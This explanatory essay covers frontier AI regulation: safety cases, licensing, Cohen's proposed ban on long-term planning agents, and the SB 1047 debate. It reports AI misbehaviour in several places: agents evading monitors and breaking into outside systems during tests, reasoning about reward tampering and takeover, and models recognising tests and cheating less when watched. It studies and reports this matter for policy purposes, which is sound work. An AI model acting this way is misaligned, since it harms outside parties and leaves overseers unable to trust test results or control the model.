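The paper also calls on major technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. At the time, an estimated 1 to 3% of AI publications were about safety. A publication count leaves out unpublished company work and doesn't measure spending, but the two figures suggest that the increase would have been very large. The paper's regulatory proposals depend on technical safety research, especially for reliable tests of dangerous abilities.

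### Worked example: a model that learns to hack

In the hospital example, suppose the law sets the milestone at breaking into the test network without human help. The developer registers its training run, and auditors get access from the start. Partway through training, the model breaks into the test network. The developer must report this, and the strict duties take effect.

The developer must now give the regulator a safety case. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024), written partly by researchers at AISI, shows how a safety case for hacking could work. The top claim is that the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. The developer breaks this claim down into risk models, each combining an attacker, a method and a target. In one, the AI system lets someone without technical expertise find and exploit flaws in critical infrastructure as effectively as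 a cybersecurity apprentice. This breakdown is valid only if the risk models include the easiest routes to harm, because the developer will argue that an AI model that cannot manage those cannot manage harder ones either.

For each risk model, the developer chooses proxy tasks, such as the puzzles that security trainees solve, and claims that an AI model that fails the puzzles would also fail at the real attack. This claim is valid only if the puzzles resemble real attacks and the tests bring out the best the model can do. The developer also lists "defeaters", or reasons the argument might fail. One is new kinds of attack, which the puzzles can't cover because nobody has thought of them yet. For those, Goemans and colleagues rely on monitoring after release and a plan to revise the safety case.

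The template is for arguing that a model is unable to do harm, so it doesn't work for a model that has just passed the milestone. Its developer has to argue either that safeguards will keep the ability from causing harm or that the model reliably won't use it. In *Safety cases for frontier AI*, Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) warned that neither argument had well-established methods. A strict regulator would therefore refuse many of the first models to pass a milestone. Buhl and colleagues accept this because they think nobody should release a sufficiently advanced system without reasonable confidence that its risk is acceptable.

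The regulator might license the model for a few vetted security firms, or halt it. If it approves a wider release and an attacker later uses the model to shut down a hospital, a court could use the safety case to decide whether the developer was negligent.

A similar sequence took place in 2026, but under a company's own rules. OpenAI had published if-then commitments, its Preparedness Framework, in December 2023. On 7 August 2026 it announced that it could not rule out that its Astra model had reached the framework's "Critical" level for hacking. Roughly, a model at that level can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), it paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements, and promised to let government agencies test the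 model. On 1 September it confirmed the Critical rating and judged its new safeguards sufficient. Two days later, 27 days after the first warning, it released the model as GPT-6 Astra, with tighter limits on access for advanced cybersecurity work.

OpenAI's commitments evidently changed its behaviour, since it delayed parts of both development and release. But the company also set the threshold, ran the tests and decided that its safeguards were good enough. That last decision takes a lot of judgement. In a test of attempts to trick it into helping with attacks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, up from 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had further layers of protection for the remaining 8.5%. Under the scheme that Bengio and colleagues propose, a regulator would decide whether those layers were enough.

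An expert public tester can also find things that the developer did not report. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) described Astra as better aligned than Sol, meaning it more reliably stayed within its instructions. On 28 September, 25 days after the release, AISI reported that Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did. These attacks tamper with software that others rely on. Both findings can be true because they come from different tests. OpenAI did disclose that Astra was harder to monitor than Sol and could sometimes evade its monitors when testers told it to. A regulator reading a safety case based on monitoring would have wanted to know all of this before the release.

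### Whether a regulator can judge a safety case

Requiring developers to prove safety gives them much of the work, but someone still has to judge the proof. Buhl and colleagues divide a safety case into four parts: the objective, the arguments, the evidence and the scope, which is the range of conditions where the argument holds. In one of their examples, the objective is a yearly probability below one in ten million of an event that kills 1,000 people or more. Showing this from experience alone, with 95% confidence, would take about 30 million years of operation without such an event. The developer therefore has to support the figure by argument, and the reviewer has to check the argument for weak steps. Goemans and colleagues avoid numerical thresholds because nobody can yet evaluate them reliably for frontier AI.

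Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026). Regulators of nuclear plants, oil and gas installations and railways approve a safety case before they license a facility. Practitioners mostly consider the method effective, though Buhl and colleagues found little empirical evidence that it is. Feakins and colleagues warn of "paper safety", when a safety case becomes a bureaucratic exercise that confirms a decision already made. They think AI developers are at risk of this because their safety cases concentrate on tests of the finished model. Engineers trust an aircraft because of careful decisions throughout its design, not only because of its test flights. Their concern supports the demand in *Science* for auditors to have access from the start of development.

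A recent trial shows what reviewing a safety case involves. Google DeepMind had published a safety case arguing that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming (covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend). Six outside reviewers, whose combined expertise covered safety engineering, machine learning, AI testing and governance, examined it for *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026). Each reviewer spent about a day a week on it for three months, and their combined time came to about four months of full-time work.

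DeepMind argued that a scheming model would need two abilities to cause severe harm, stealth at the level of the best humans and a basic awareness of its own situation, and that Gemini lacked at least one of them. The reviewers found that DeepMind had not defined "severe harm", so they had to supply their own definition, such as losses above $1 billion. They could not tell whether "internal deployment" meant a few teams or all of Google, with its roughly 185,000 employees. They also disputed that severe harm requires stealth. Nobody had hidden anything when a single faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million computers in 2024, or when the trading firm Knight Capital lost over $460 million in 2012 after an erroneous software change led to 45 minutes of unintended orders. The reviewers concluded that the tests gave only weak support to the claim that Gemini would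 lack these abilities in real use.

Some of these objections take little knowledge of AI to raise. A competent official from another industry could see that a key term has no definition, and might well remember the CrowdStrike outage. But it takes specialists to judge whether a test would reveal an ability the model was hiding, or whether poor test results carry over to real use. A regulator without that expertise could reject an incomplete safety case, but it could not tell whether a well-written one was sound. It would have to reject sound and unsound cases alike, which would keep safe models off the market, or approve them all, which would make the requirement worthless. Shifting the burden of proof reduces how much expertise a government needs, but some of that expertise must still be of a high standard.

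It also has to be available quickly. The review took three months, while Astra went from first warning to release in under four weeks. Six people working full time could do four person-months of work in about three weeks, so an agency with enough staff might keep up. But that would cover only one round of comments on one kind of risk, and the reviewers leave open whether a faster process is possible.

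The problem also affects customers, such as a company that builds hospital software on a frontier model. The company needs the developer's safety case to write its own, but developers do not currently provide one, as Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues noted in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026).

### Licensing, large companies and capture

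When the first version of the *Science* paper appeared, some developers and commentators objected that licensing would favour large companies, which can handle the administrative work. Bengio called this a "completely false argument", because only companies building the largest and most capable models would need a licence. Russell called the related charge that large AI companies want regulation to shut out small ones "utter nonsense on stilts". He pointed out that sandwich shops face more regulations than AI companies do, and tens of thousands of new cafes and restaurants still open every year.

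Russell's comparison shows that new businesses can thrive under regulation, but the owner of a sandwich shop does not have to persuade an official with a long technical argument that a new kind of sandwich is safe. Bengio's reply is stronger, at least while only very expensive training runs produce models that need a licence. It will weaken as training gets cheaper. In *The Closing Window* (2026), Peter Barnett of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group in Berkeley, cites estimates that the computing power needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. Even at the slowest rate, it falls 27-fold in three years, so a fixed hacking milestone would soon apply to small companies and university laboratories. The regulator could raise the milestone to spare them, but a model that can break into a hospital's computers is just as dangerous if it was cheap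 to train.

A second worry is regulatory capture, in which companies come to control their regulator. Bengio was more concerned that companies would weaken the law while legislators were still writing it. Buhl and colleagues found that safety cases could make capture either more or less likely than fixed rules would. Reviewing a safety case takes judgement, which leaves room for favours, and a regulator that never has to write detailed rules may come to depend on the industry for its knowledge. But lobbyists may find it easier to influence a public rule-making process than the review of a single case. Fixed rules are clearer and easier for outsiders to check, but they are hard to write for a technology that changes as fast as AI.

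Buhl and colleagues suggest that regulators require safety cases for the most advanced models, learn from them which safeguards work, and then turn those safeguards into fixed rules for later models of similar ability. This would also help small developers. A university laboratory that reached the hacking milestone three years after OpenAI could follow a known list of requirements instead of having to develop its own argument that its model is safe.

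Governments could also introduce the powers in stages. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes that companies first notify the government of large training runs, later submit a risk assessment before each one, and eventually need approval in advance, as they already do for rocket launches and some high-risk biological experiments. The regulator would then gain experience before its bad decisions could do much damage. But this approach would take years, and the case for fast-acting regulators assumes that governments may not have that long.

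### Resilience instead of restriction

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, oppose any licensing of AI models. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that AI is a general-purpose technology like electricity or the internet, and that its effects will arrive gradually as organisations learn to use it. They see licensing as a form of nonproliferation, the attempt to restrict powerful AI to a few actors, and they think this would fail and make people less safe.

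Part of their argument is that restriction would be hard to enforce, because the knowledge needed to build capable models is already widespread, training costs keep falling, and malicious developers can ignore a licence requirement. Governments would have to compensate with increasingly intrusive controls. They also argue that restriction would make society more fragile. If thousands of services depended on the same few models, a flaw in one model would affect every service that used it, much as computer worms in the 2000s spread through the many machines that ran Windows. Only researchers inside a few companies would have the deep access that good safety research requires.

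They also object on political grounds that a state violates a basic principle of liberal democracy when it restricts people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. In their view, estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe are such beliefs, since there are no similar past events to count and no precise model to calculate from.

Narayanan and Kapoor would rather governments invested in resilience, meaning society's capacity to limit the damage when something goes wrong. For hacking, that means helping hospitals, schools and power grid operators find and fix their security weaknesses. For biological weapons, it means screening orders for synthetic DNA and tracking dangerous materials, which helps whether or not the attacker used AI.

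Narayanan and Kapoor disagree with the *Science* paper mainly about licences and the power to halt a model. They also want developers to be transparent, and they support incident reporting, whistleblower protection and more technical expertise in government. These measures cover most of what Bengio and colleagues call government insight.

They returned to the subject in 2026 in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*. They suggest that an intervention is more extraordinary if it acts on anticipated rather than demonstrated harm, restricts people who are not directly responsible for the harm, or bypasses the normal process of government, for instance by emergency order. The more of these apply, the stronger the justification has to be. Licensing as proposed in *Science* has the first two features, but would not have the third if a legislature passed it into law. They consider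 testing before release a fairly mild measure that could give defenders more time to prepare.

Narayanan and Kapoor were replying to the writer Derek Thompson, who accepts much of what they say about the economy but not about safety. Thompson argues that AI differs from earlier technologies because it develops abilities that even its developers did not expect, and that this justifies stopping companies from selling products that are too dangerous. *AI is not normal technology*, an essay on LessWrong, argues that gradual effects do not show that AI is continuous with past technologies or that people can control it without technical breakthroughs, but allows that Narayanan and Kapoor's policy conclusions may be correct.

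Narayanan and Kapoor argued that a badly behaved system would fail in less important settings, and that its developers would shut it down and redesign it long before anyone trusted it with anything important. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents compromised the systems of another company, Hugging Face, while taking a hacking test. OpenAI responded much as Narayanan and Kapoor would predict, by pausing some training for two weeks and strengthening its safeguards. But the agents had already harmed an outside company, so failure was not safe even in this supposedly less important setting.

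Kapoor and Narayanan say restriction can gain a few months at most, because open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, soon catch up with the best closed ones. The evidence supports them. In 2025 open-weight models were 6 to 10 months behind in hacking ability by AISI's internal tests, and by August 2026 the gap was about four months, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. But AISI sees those months as a chance for defenders with access to the strongest models to fix their systems before attackers get the same tools. On this view, restriction is useful only if governments also invest in resilience, which achieves more when restriction has given defenders some time.

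Resilience also depends on capable government, perhaps even more than licensing does. Kapoor and Narayanan concede this. Their programme needs legislation, funding, early warning systems and cooperation between many agencies, and they write that the United States is "not great at normal policymaking". If governments cannot hire enough experts to review the safety cases of a few companies, they may also struggle to help every hospital and school defend its computers.

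### How governments could lose the ability to intervene

The *Science* paper asks governments to prepare powers that they might need later. Barnett asks whether those powers would still work by then. The paper considers a strict regime, in which states ban training runs above a certain amount of computing power, gather AI chips in monitored data centres, restrict some research and verify one another's compliance. Barnett identifies 15 ways in which this could become difficult or impossible, in four groups:

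- governments lose track of the chips;
- better methods let developers train dangerous models with few chips, or with chips spread over many small sites;
- someone trains or releases a catastrophically dangerous model;
- restraint becomes politically unworkable, for example because the economy depends on AI or because states refuse inspections.

Barnett rates five of the 15 as almost impossible to reverse and another six as difficult. The almost irreversible ones are advances in algorithms, new and more efficient kinds of AI, and the development or release of dangerous models, including ones that can survive without human help. Researchers can't unlearn a discovery, and a finished model is very easy to copy. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 specialised chips, but running it takes only a few, and the largest open models fit into about a terabyte of storage. If a company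 said it had deleted a dangerous model, a rival state would have no way to verify that every copy was gone.

This exposes a weakness in automatic triggers. A trigger takes effect when a test shows that a model has reached a milestone, but by then the model exists. If the milestone is the dangerous ability itself, the law applies too late to prevent the model from being stolen or copied. Bengio and colleagues partly anticipated this by calling for large safety margins and for ways to predict abilities before training. Barnett doubts that anyone can yet set such margins well. Before developers train a model, nobody knows what abilities it will have, and nobody knows how many untracked chips would be too many, so governments may recognise a point of no return only after passing it.

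Barnett's analysis assumes that governments may one day want to halt frontier training by limiting computing power. As the paper acknowledges, it applies less to a government that plans to rely on liability or company reports. The regime would also be very intrusive, since officials might have to interview AI researchers regularly about their work, which is close to the escalation that Narayanan and Kapoor predicted. Both sides agree that cheaper training and the spread of chips will make restriction steadily harder. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that governments should put their effort elsewhere, while Barnett concludes that they should act before it is too late. Which of them is right depends largely on whether resilience would be enough protection against the worst systems. It might well be enough against cheaper hacking, but this is much less likely for an AI system that people cannot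 shut down.

For now, Barnett recommends more modest steps than the full regime. Governments would track AI chips, keep chip production concentrated in a few places, and require companies to report their models' capabilities, their stocks of chips and any incidents. They would also protect whistleblowers, and might station permanent inspectors at AI companies, as the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission does at power plants. Narayanan and Kapoor would reject the chip controls as a means of nonproliferation, but they, like Bengio and colleagues, have endorsed incident reporting and whistleblower protection.

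## The 2024 proposal to prohibit agents that cannot be tested safely

Much of the evidence in a safety case for an AI system comes from tests. "Regulating advanced artificial agents", which *Science* published in April 2024, argues that tests cannot provide this evidence for one class of system. Michael Cohen, a computer scientist at Berkeley, wrote the paper with Noam Kolt, Bengio, Gillian Hadfield and Russell. They want governments to stop developers from building the most capable systems of this class.

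### Long-term planning agents

Cohen and his co-authors call these systems long-term planning agents. They define such an agent as an algorithm designed to produce plans, and to prefer one plan to another when it expects the first to serve a given goal better over a long time horizon. In a September 2024 podcast interview with the Center for AI Policy, Cohen gave long-horizon reinforcement learning agents as the central example. These agents learn by trial and error to take the actions that earn the most reward, a number that the developer's software calculates.

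Suppose a hospital wants an AI system to keep its computers running. One developer trains a model on records of a good administrator's work, so that it predicts what the administrator would do next and does that. Another developer uses reinforcement learning, with a reward for every hour that the computers run during a year. Unlike the first system, the resulting agent is a long-term planner, because it takes whatever actions it estimates will earn the most reward over the year, including ones that no administrator would think of.

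Cohen considers imitators much safer, however intelligent they become. A model may need more than human intelligence to predict exactly what a person will write, but the text it produces will still be only about as effective as the person's. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) describes an imitator designed to underestimate how likely the human is to take each action. With the remaining probability, the human chooses the action instead. This happens less often as the imitator learns, and events should unfold much as if the human had been in charge throughout. Cohen concedes that somebody might retrain an imitator to pursue another goal and so bring out its hidden ability.

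The time horizon is also a design choice. *MONA* (2025) compares ordinary reinforcement learning with a short-sighted kind, in which the agent optimizes only its current step and an overseer's approval of that step. Unlike an ordinary agent, the short-sighted one has no incentive to control later states and rewards, only current ones, but it could still gain by misleading the overseer. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), by Bengio and others, explains that long horizons matter because any plan for taking control of humanity would probably be complex and take a long time.

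### The incentive to control the reward

Nothing in the definition makes these agents dangerous. Cohen thinks that some possible long-term planners would be "magnificent", but that nobody knows how to build them. The case for danger comes from an earlier paper by Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne, which makes these assumptions:

- the agent forms hypotheses about the world at least as well as people do;
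- it gathers information whenever that is worth more than it costs;
- it cannot rule out in advance that tampering with the source of its reward would bring high reward;
- trying this would not be extremely costly;
- some course of action open to it would succeed in taking control from people.

In the hospital, a monitoring program checks the computers and sends the agent its reward. Everything the agent has seen fits two hypotheses, that it earns reward when the computers run or that it earns reward when the program reports that they do. The agent has reason to find out which is right, and if it takes over the program, it can get the maximum reward whatever happens to the hospital. The staff threaten that reward because they could still repair the program or switch the agent off. The risk of interruption never falls to zero, and the agent can always reduce it further by using more energy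 and resources. Cohen therefore considers human extinction a likely side effect.

The assumption about tampering is the most doubtful. Training strengthens whatever behaviour earned reward, so it might produce a system that pursues working computers rather than the reward number. Cohen accepts that the assumption fits people poorly, since many would refuse to enter a machine that fed them pleasant experiences. But he argues that an agent that considers different explanations of what brings reward will earn more of it in a complicated world, so the most capable agents will probably do this. This prediction is reasonable, but it depends on how closely real systems resemble the ideal reward-maximizer.

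### Why a passed test proves little

Testers can learn whether an agent would take an opportunity to escape human control only by offering it one. If the opportunity is real, the test itself may cause the disaster. If it is fake, the agent may notice, and an agent that plans ahead then has a good reason to behave so that it passes the test and is released.

Passing a test is weaker evidence of safety when unsafe agents can recognize the test. Suppose an agent is equally likely to be safe or unsafe, safe agents always pass, and unsafe agents pass only if they recognize the test. If unsafe agents recognize it 10% of the time, a pass lowers the probability that the agent is unsafe from 50% to about 9%. If they recognize it 90% of the time, a pass lowers that probability only to 47%. A failure is still good evidence of danger in both cases.

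In *AI Agents Should be Regulated*, Osogami (2025) compares agents that cannot be tested safely to Volkswagen's diesel cars, which ran cleanly only when their software detected an emissions test. Researchers exposed the company by measuring the cars' emissions on ordinary roads. Those measurements were possible because a polluting car on the road is not a catastrophe, whereas an agent that might escape control cannot be safely tested under real conditions.

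Cohen also warns against relying on a record of successful tests. Even if hundreds of studies over several years showed that fake opportunities to misbehave reliably exposed unsafe agents, those results would not apply to the first agent that recognized such an opportunity as fake.

Tests harmed outsiders in 2026, even without an agent of the kind Cohen fears. AISI gave agents internet access during a hacking test to match the tools of a real attacker, and in a small number of runs the agents took sustained action against real people. The institute paused its riskiest hacking tests. By 1 October it had tightened internet access, added real-time monitoring and resumed most of its work, as it reported in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). Better engineering can evidently make tests safer, but every restriction also makes a test less like real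 use, and so perhaps easier for an agent to recognize.

### What researchers have found about test recognition

Cohen's argument was largely theoretical in 2024, but since 2025 researchers have measured how well models recognize tests and found that they do so fairly well. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, showed 12 models 746 transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked which were which. Given one transcript of each kind, the weakest models rated the test as more test-like about 76% of the time and the best, Claude Opus 4.6, about 89%, compared with 50% for guessing. Each company's newest model did better than its older ones. Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests*, reported that Chinese models went from almost no such ability to nearly the American level within months.

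Evidence conflicts on whether models that can recognize a test when asked also act on that recognition. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models at OpenAI and found that all of them handled warnings and restrictions worse in tests than in comparable real use. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test measured did. True and false descriptions moved the results in opposite directions.

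Other findings are closer to what Cohen predicted. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a quick and tentative experiment in which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs on one task, but in only 7% when told that the task measured its behaviour. The previous version's rate hardly changed, from 57% to 53%. Anthropic examined the internal workings of Claude Mythos 5.2 and judged that awareness of being tested had shaped a real choice in 43% of its audit transcripts, compared with 32 to 36% for three earlier models. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the company gave almost no indication of whether those choices made the model look better or worse.

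Models can recognize tests, and some change their behaviour as a result, but nobody has shown that models generally behave well during tests in order to be released. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that one outside evaluator has already declined to issue a safety assessment because the model seemed to recognize the test.

The same paper describes an experiment that could weaken Cohen's conclusion. Researchers trained a model to behave differently when it recognized a test, then adjusted its internal activity until it behaved in the test as it did with real users. If testers could do this reliably, passing a test would again be evidence of how an agent would behave with real users. So far the method has worked on a model trained for the experiment, and testers would need a way to know whether it had also worked on an agent with a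 reason to hide its behavior.

### The ban, and what could lift it

*Regulating Advanced Artificial Agents* (2024), a notice from CHAI, Cohen's research centre at Berkeley, reports the authors' conclusion that developers "should not be permitted to build sufficiently capable LTPAs", or long-term planning agents. The authors also want strict controls on the resources needed to build one. Regulators would list the abilities an agent would need to escape control, estimate what resources could produce them, and forbid any long-term planner trained with that level of resources. Regulators would have to track those resources because a rule based on the finished agent's demonstrated abilities would depend on tests that the authors distrust.

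This proposal is the strongest form of the case for regulation. "Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress", also published in *Science* in 2024, calls for laws because companies in a race may skip safety checks or judge the results too generously. In theory, a careful company with unlimited time could solve that problem alone. Cohen and his co-authors argue that no adequate safety check exists for the agents they want to prohibit, so neither a more careful company nor a more expert regulator could carry one out. The only safe choice is then not to build the agent, but a company that makes this choice alone leaves its rivals free to build one.

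They consider it impossible to establish safety by watching how the agent behaves. Cohen would relax the ban if better theory gave people good reason for confidence, and has worked on such a theory. Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, describe an agent whose real rewards always lie between 0 and 1, but which treats a very large loss, −L, as possible. After a long run of high rewards, it has little to gain from trying anything new and a great deal to lose. If it expects 0.9 from carrying on as usual and L is 1,000, a scheme that otherwise guarantees a reward of 1 is not worth more than about a 1 in 10,000 risk of that loss. When its expected reward falls below a fixed level, the agent hands control to a trusted mentor, who may be a person.

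Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the agent eventually does at least about as well as its best mentor almost all the time, and that it never causes certain simple kinds of unprecedented event before a mentor has done so. A regulator could rely on a proof like this without tricking the agent. But the proof guarantees the agent's safety only if its mentors are safe, and it applies to an ideal agent that no computer can run exactly.

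### Whether the definition covers the agents of 2026

The coding and research agents of 2026 are hard to classify under the proposal. Their developers first train a model to imitate human text, then use reinforcement learning to make it better at long tasks. In 2024 Cohen called chatbots made this way an "unholy hybrid", technically reinforcement learners but weak ones, because most of their ability came from imitation. That description fits less well as developers use more reinforcement learning. In the abstract of a March 2026 talk, *The loss of control of AI* (Cohen, 2026), Cohen warns that AI companies may be heading towards agents with an incentive to take control.

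These agents make plans, and reinforcement favours the plans that finish the task, so they fit most of the definition. It is unclear whether they have "a long time horizon", because the definition doesn't specify a length. An agent may work for a day and take thousands of steps, which is long compared with answering a question but short compared with running a company. A developer could argue that the agent's time horizon ends with the task.

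Cohen has proposed an agent for which that argument would work. It can affect only a sealed room and maximizes only the reward it receives before anyone opens the door, so influencing the outside world would not increase that reward. A coding agent with internet access can affect the outside world while its task is still running, so a short task does not give the same protection. The definition probably covers the most autonomous agents of 2026, and the ban would then depend on whether they are capable enough to escape human control. Several have broken into outside systems during tests, but none has prevented people from shutting it down.

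Someone would have to decide which agents the ban covers, and Cohen did not name an agency to do so in the interview. The decision would depend on how much reinforcement the developer used, over how many steps and for what reward, and only the developer knows this. A regulator would need both the power to demand the training records and staff who could understand them, so even a flat ban depends on the expertise that Bengio and colleagues asked for in May 2024.

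### Objections and replies

Cohen admits that the ban would stop some harmless agents because its definition is broad. Research could narrow the category, but Cohen does not expect a very tight boundary and thinks governments cannot wait for one. Meanwhile, the law could exempt pure imitators and anything trained with too little computing power to be a threat. The exemption for imitators would not cover most useful agents, because they are hybrids.

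Osogami agrees that capable long-term planners should not be built, but objects to using computing power to identify them. Laws and proposals have used thresholds of 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ operations, which Osogami calls arbitrary. Meta's Llama 3.1, trained with roughly 4 × 10²⁵, falls between them. A training threshold also leaves out the computation an agent uses while it works, which accounts for much of its ability to reason. Cohen called the measure crude and suggested that the right limit might be ten to the power of twenty-something or perhaps thirty-something, a range too wide to give a regulator much guidance.

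Osogami would instead limit how many actions an agent may take before a person steps in. If experience shows that every sequence of a given length is very safe, the regulator allows one more step. This is easier to apply to a coding agent than a rule about horizons, because an inspector can count actions. But behaving well over 1,000 steps also amounts to passing a test, and an agent with a long-term plan could behave well until the limit was high enough to carry out the plan.

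*Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* (2025) proposes mandatory tests before release, like crash tests for cars, to show that an agent stays controllable under pressure. This requirement would be sensible for most current agents, since they fail many such tests and the failures are informative. However, the proposal includes no solution for an agent that passes because it recognized the test.

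A more basic objection is that the danger is speculative. Bommasani, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy*, want policy to rest on scientific evidence and to help produce more of it. Cohen complains that academics who dismiss the argument as speculation rarely say which premise is false. That is a fair point, but if good test results can never count against the argument, governments have to judge it on theory alone, and they will reasonably ask for more than theory before they prohibit a profitable technology. Cohen conceded in 2024 that the idea might need more careful academic study before any law passed.

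The ban's weakest point is enforcement abroad. Cohen proposed that the United States restrict other countries' access to the necessary hardware, or sign treaties with them and verify that they comply. By 2026 Cohen emphasized cooperation more. The known remedies (pessimism like that of the golden handcuffs, imitation of humans, and short horizons) all seem to make a system less capable, so a country that adopts them on its own falls behind. Cohen concludes that avoiding a "race to the bottom" will take international coordination.

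## Researchers for and against California's frontier AI bills

In 2024 California came close to enacting the first AI safety law in the United States. State senator Scott Wiener introduced Senate Bill 1047 (SB 1047) that February. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #40*, the center's action fund co-sponsored the bill. The center had earlier published the one-sentence statement on extinction, but a bill needs details that the statement could omit, such as which models it covers and what happens to a developer that breaks it. Hinton, Bengio and LeCun had all signed the research letter of January 2015, but they disagreed about SB 1047.

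### What SB 1047 would have required

The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a computing cost above $100 million, as well as large retrained versions of those models. The bill was meant to prevent "critical harms", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. Harm did not count if the model had only supplied information that an ordinary person could find elsewhere.

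Before training a covered model, a developer had to secure it against theft, be able to shut it down completely, and write a safety protocol explaining how the developer would test the model and when it would shut the model down. Before release, the developer had to assess whether the model could cause critical harm, keep records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests, and take reasonable care to put safeguards in place. It could not release the model if an unreasonable risk remained. Operators of large computing clusters had to identify any customer buying enough capacity to train a covered model.

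The bill would not have required an official to approve a model in advance. In the hospital example, the developer would have decided for itself whether its model's refusals were reliable enough, and the state attorney general could have challenged that decision in court. The bill would also have created a nine-member Board of Frontier Models, with seats for experts in AI safety, weapons and cybersecurity. A state agency would have updated the computing thresholds every year, subject to the board's approval.

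### The letters in favour

Bengio, Hinton, Russell and the Harvard law professor Lawrence Lessig (2024) called SB 1047 "the bare minimum for effective regulation" in *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell*, dated 7 August. They pointed out that the bill had no licensing, relied on companies' own risk assessments, and did not hold companies strictly liable for catastrophes. Bengio, Hinton and Russell were settling for much less than they had sought three months earlier in *Science*, where they asked for regulators able to license and halt the most capable systems.

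Opponents said the bill would drive start-ups out of California. The four professors replied that few start-ups could spend $100 million on training a model, and that leaving would not help those that could, because the bill applied to any developer doing business in the state. They answered investors who dismissed the risks as science fiction by saying that, if so, companies should not object to being accountable for them. This last argument is weaker, because a company has to pay for tests, audits and lawyers even if no catastrophe occurs.

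Employees of AI companies published their own statement in September. Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill* (2024) reported that they wrote it was "feasible and appropriate" for companies to test whether their most powerful models could cause severe harm. The signatories included Jan Leike, a former head of safety research at OpenAI, and the head of legal at Elon Musk's company xAI. Their support mattered because some of them would have had to carry out the duties that opponents had called impractical. OpenAI opposed the bill. Anthropic concluded, after amendments in August, that the benefits probably outweighed the costs.

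In an *Open Letter Supporting SB1047 from Academics*, the signatories said they had differing views of the bill and of AI's risks but thought the governor should sign it.

### The case for open models

The best-known opponent was Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist whose ImageNet collection of labelled pictures helped start the modern AI boom. In an August 2024 article, she argued that the bill would punish developers for misuse they could not foresee and discourage companies from releasing open-weight models. University laboratories cannot afford to train frontier models, so they study the ones that companies give away. Bengio replied in *California's AI safety bill will protect consumers and innovation* (2024), calling the bill a "light touch and measured first step".

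Andrew Ng, who co-founded the research team Google Brain, objected to regulating models at all. He compared a model to an electric motor, which can drive a dialysis machine or a guided bomb, and argued that the law should regulate each use instead of the motor. A coalition letter published by the trade association NetChoice (2024) likewise objected that the bill "regulates model development instead of misuse". LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, which released its Llama models openly, warned that regulating basic research and development would stifle innovation. Dozens of academics, many at the University of California, signed a letter against the bill. They worried that it would harm open models and their students' careers, and they considered existing methods of forecasting AI's dangers unscientific.

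Ng and LeCun had already defended open models in October 2023. On the eve of the first international AI safety summit, held in Britain, they signed a statement on AI safety and openness organised by Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser. The signatories accepted that people could abuse open models, but said the same was true of closed ones, and that public access and scrutiny generally make technology safer. They warned that hasty regulation could concentrate power in a few companies. They wanted openness to be a global priority, a phrase that echoed the extinction statement of that May.

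The text of SB 1047 supports only part of this case. Li objected to the shutdown duty, but the final version covered only copies that the developer controlled, so Meta would not have had to switch off models that others had downloaded. The testing duties were a greater burden. A developer had to consider what could happen if somebody retrained its model or removed the safeguards. A company that publishes its model cannot watch for misuse or withdraw access, as it could if it ran the model only on its own servers, so it would have found it harder to rule out an unreasonable risk.

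This extra burden reflects a difference between open and closed models. It would have mattered little for the open models of 2024, which could not cause critical harm on anything like the bill's scale. The dispute was about future models that could. Scrutiny by thousands of researchers may expose such a model's flaws, but nobody can recall the copies once an attacker has them. The academics had a stronger argument when they doubted that a developer could tell in advance whether its model was that dangerous, a problem that Bengio and his co-authors had also acknowledged in *Science*.

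### The veto and the working group

The Assembly passed the bill by 48 votes to 16 and the Senate by 30 to 9, according to the encyclopedia entry *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. Eight members of Congress from California had already opposed it. After the August amendments, the House Science Committee Democrats (2024) wrote that there were "still substantial problems" with its underlying approach.

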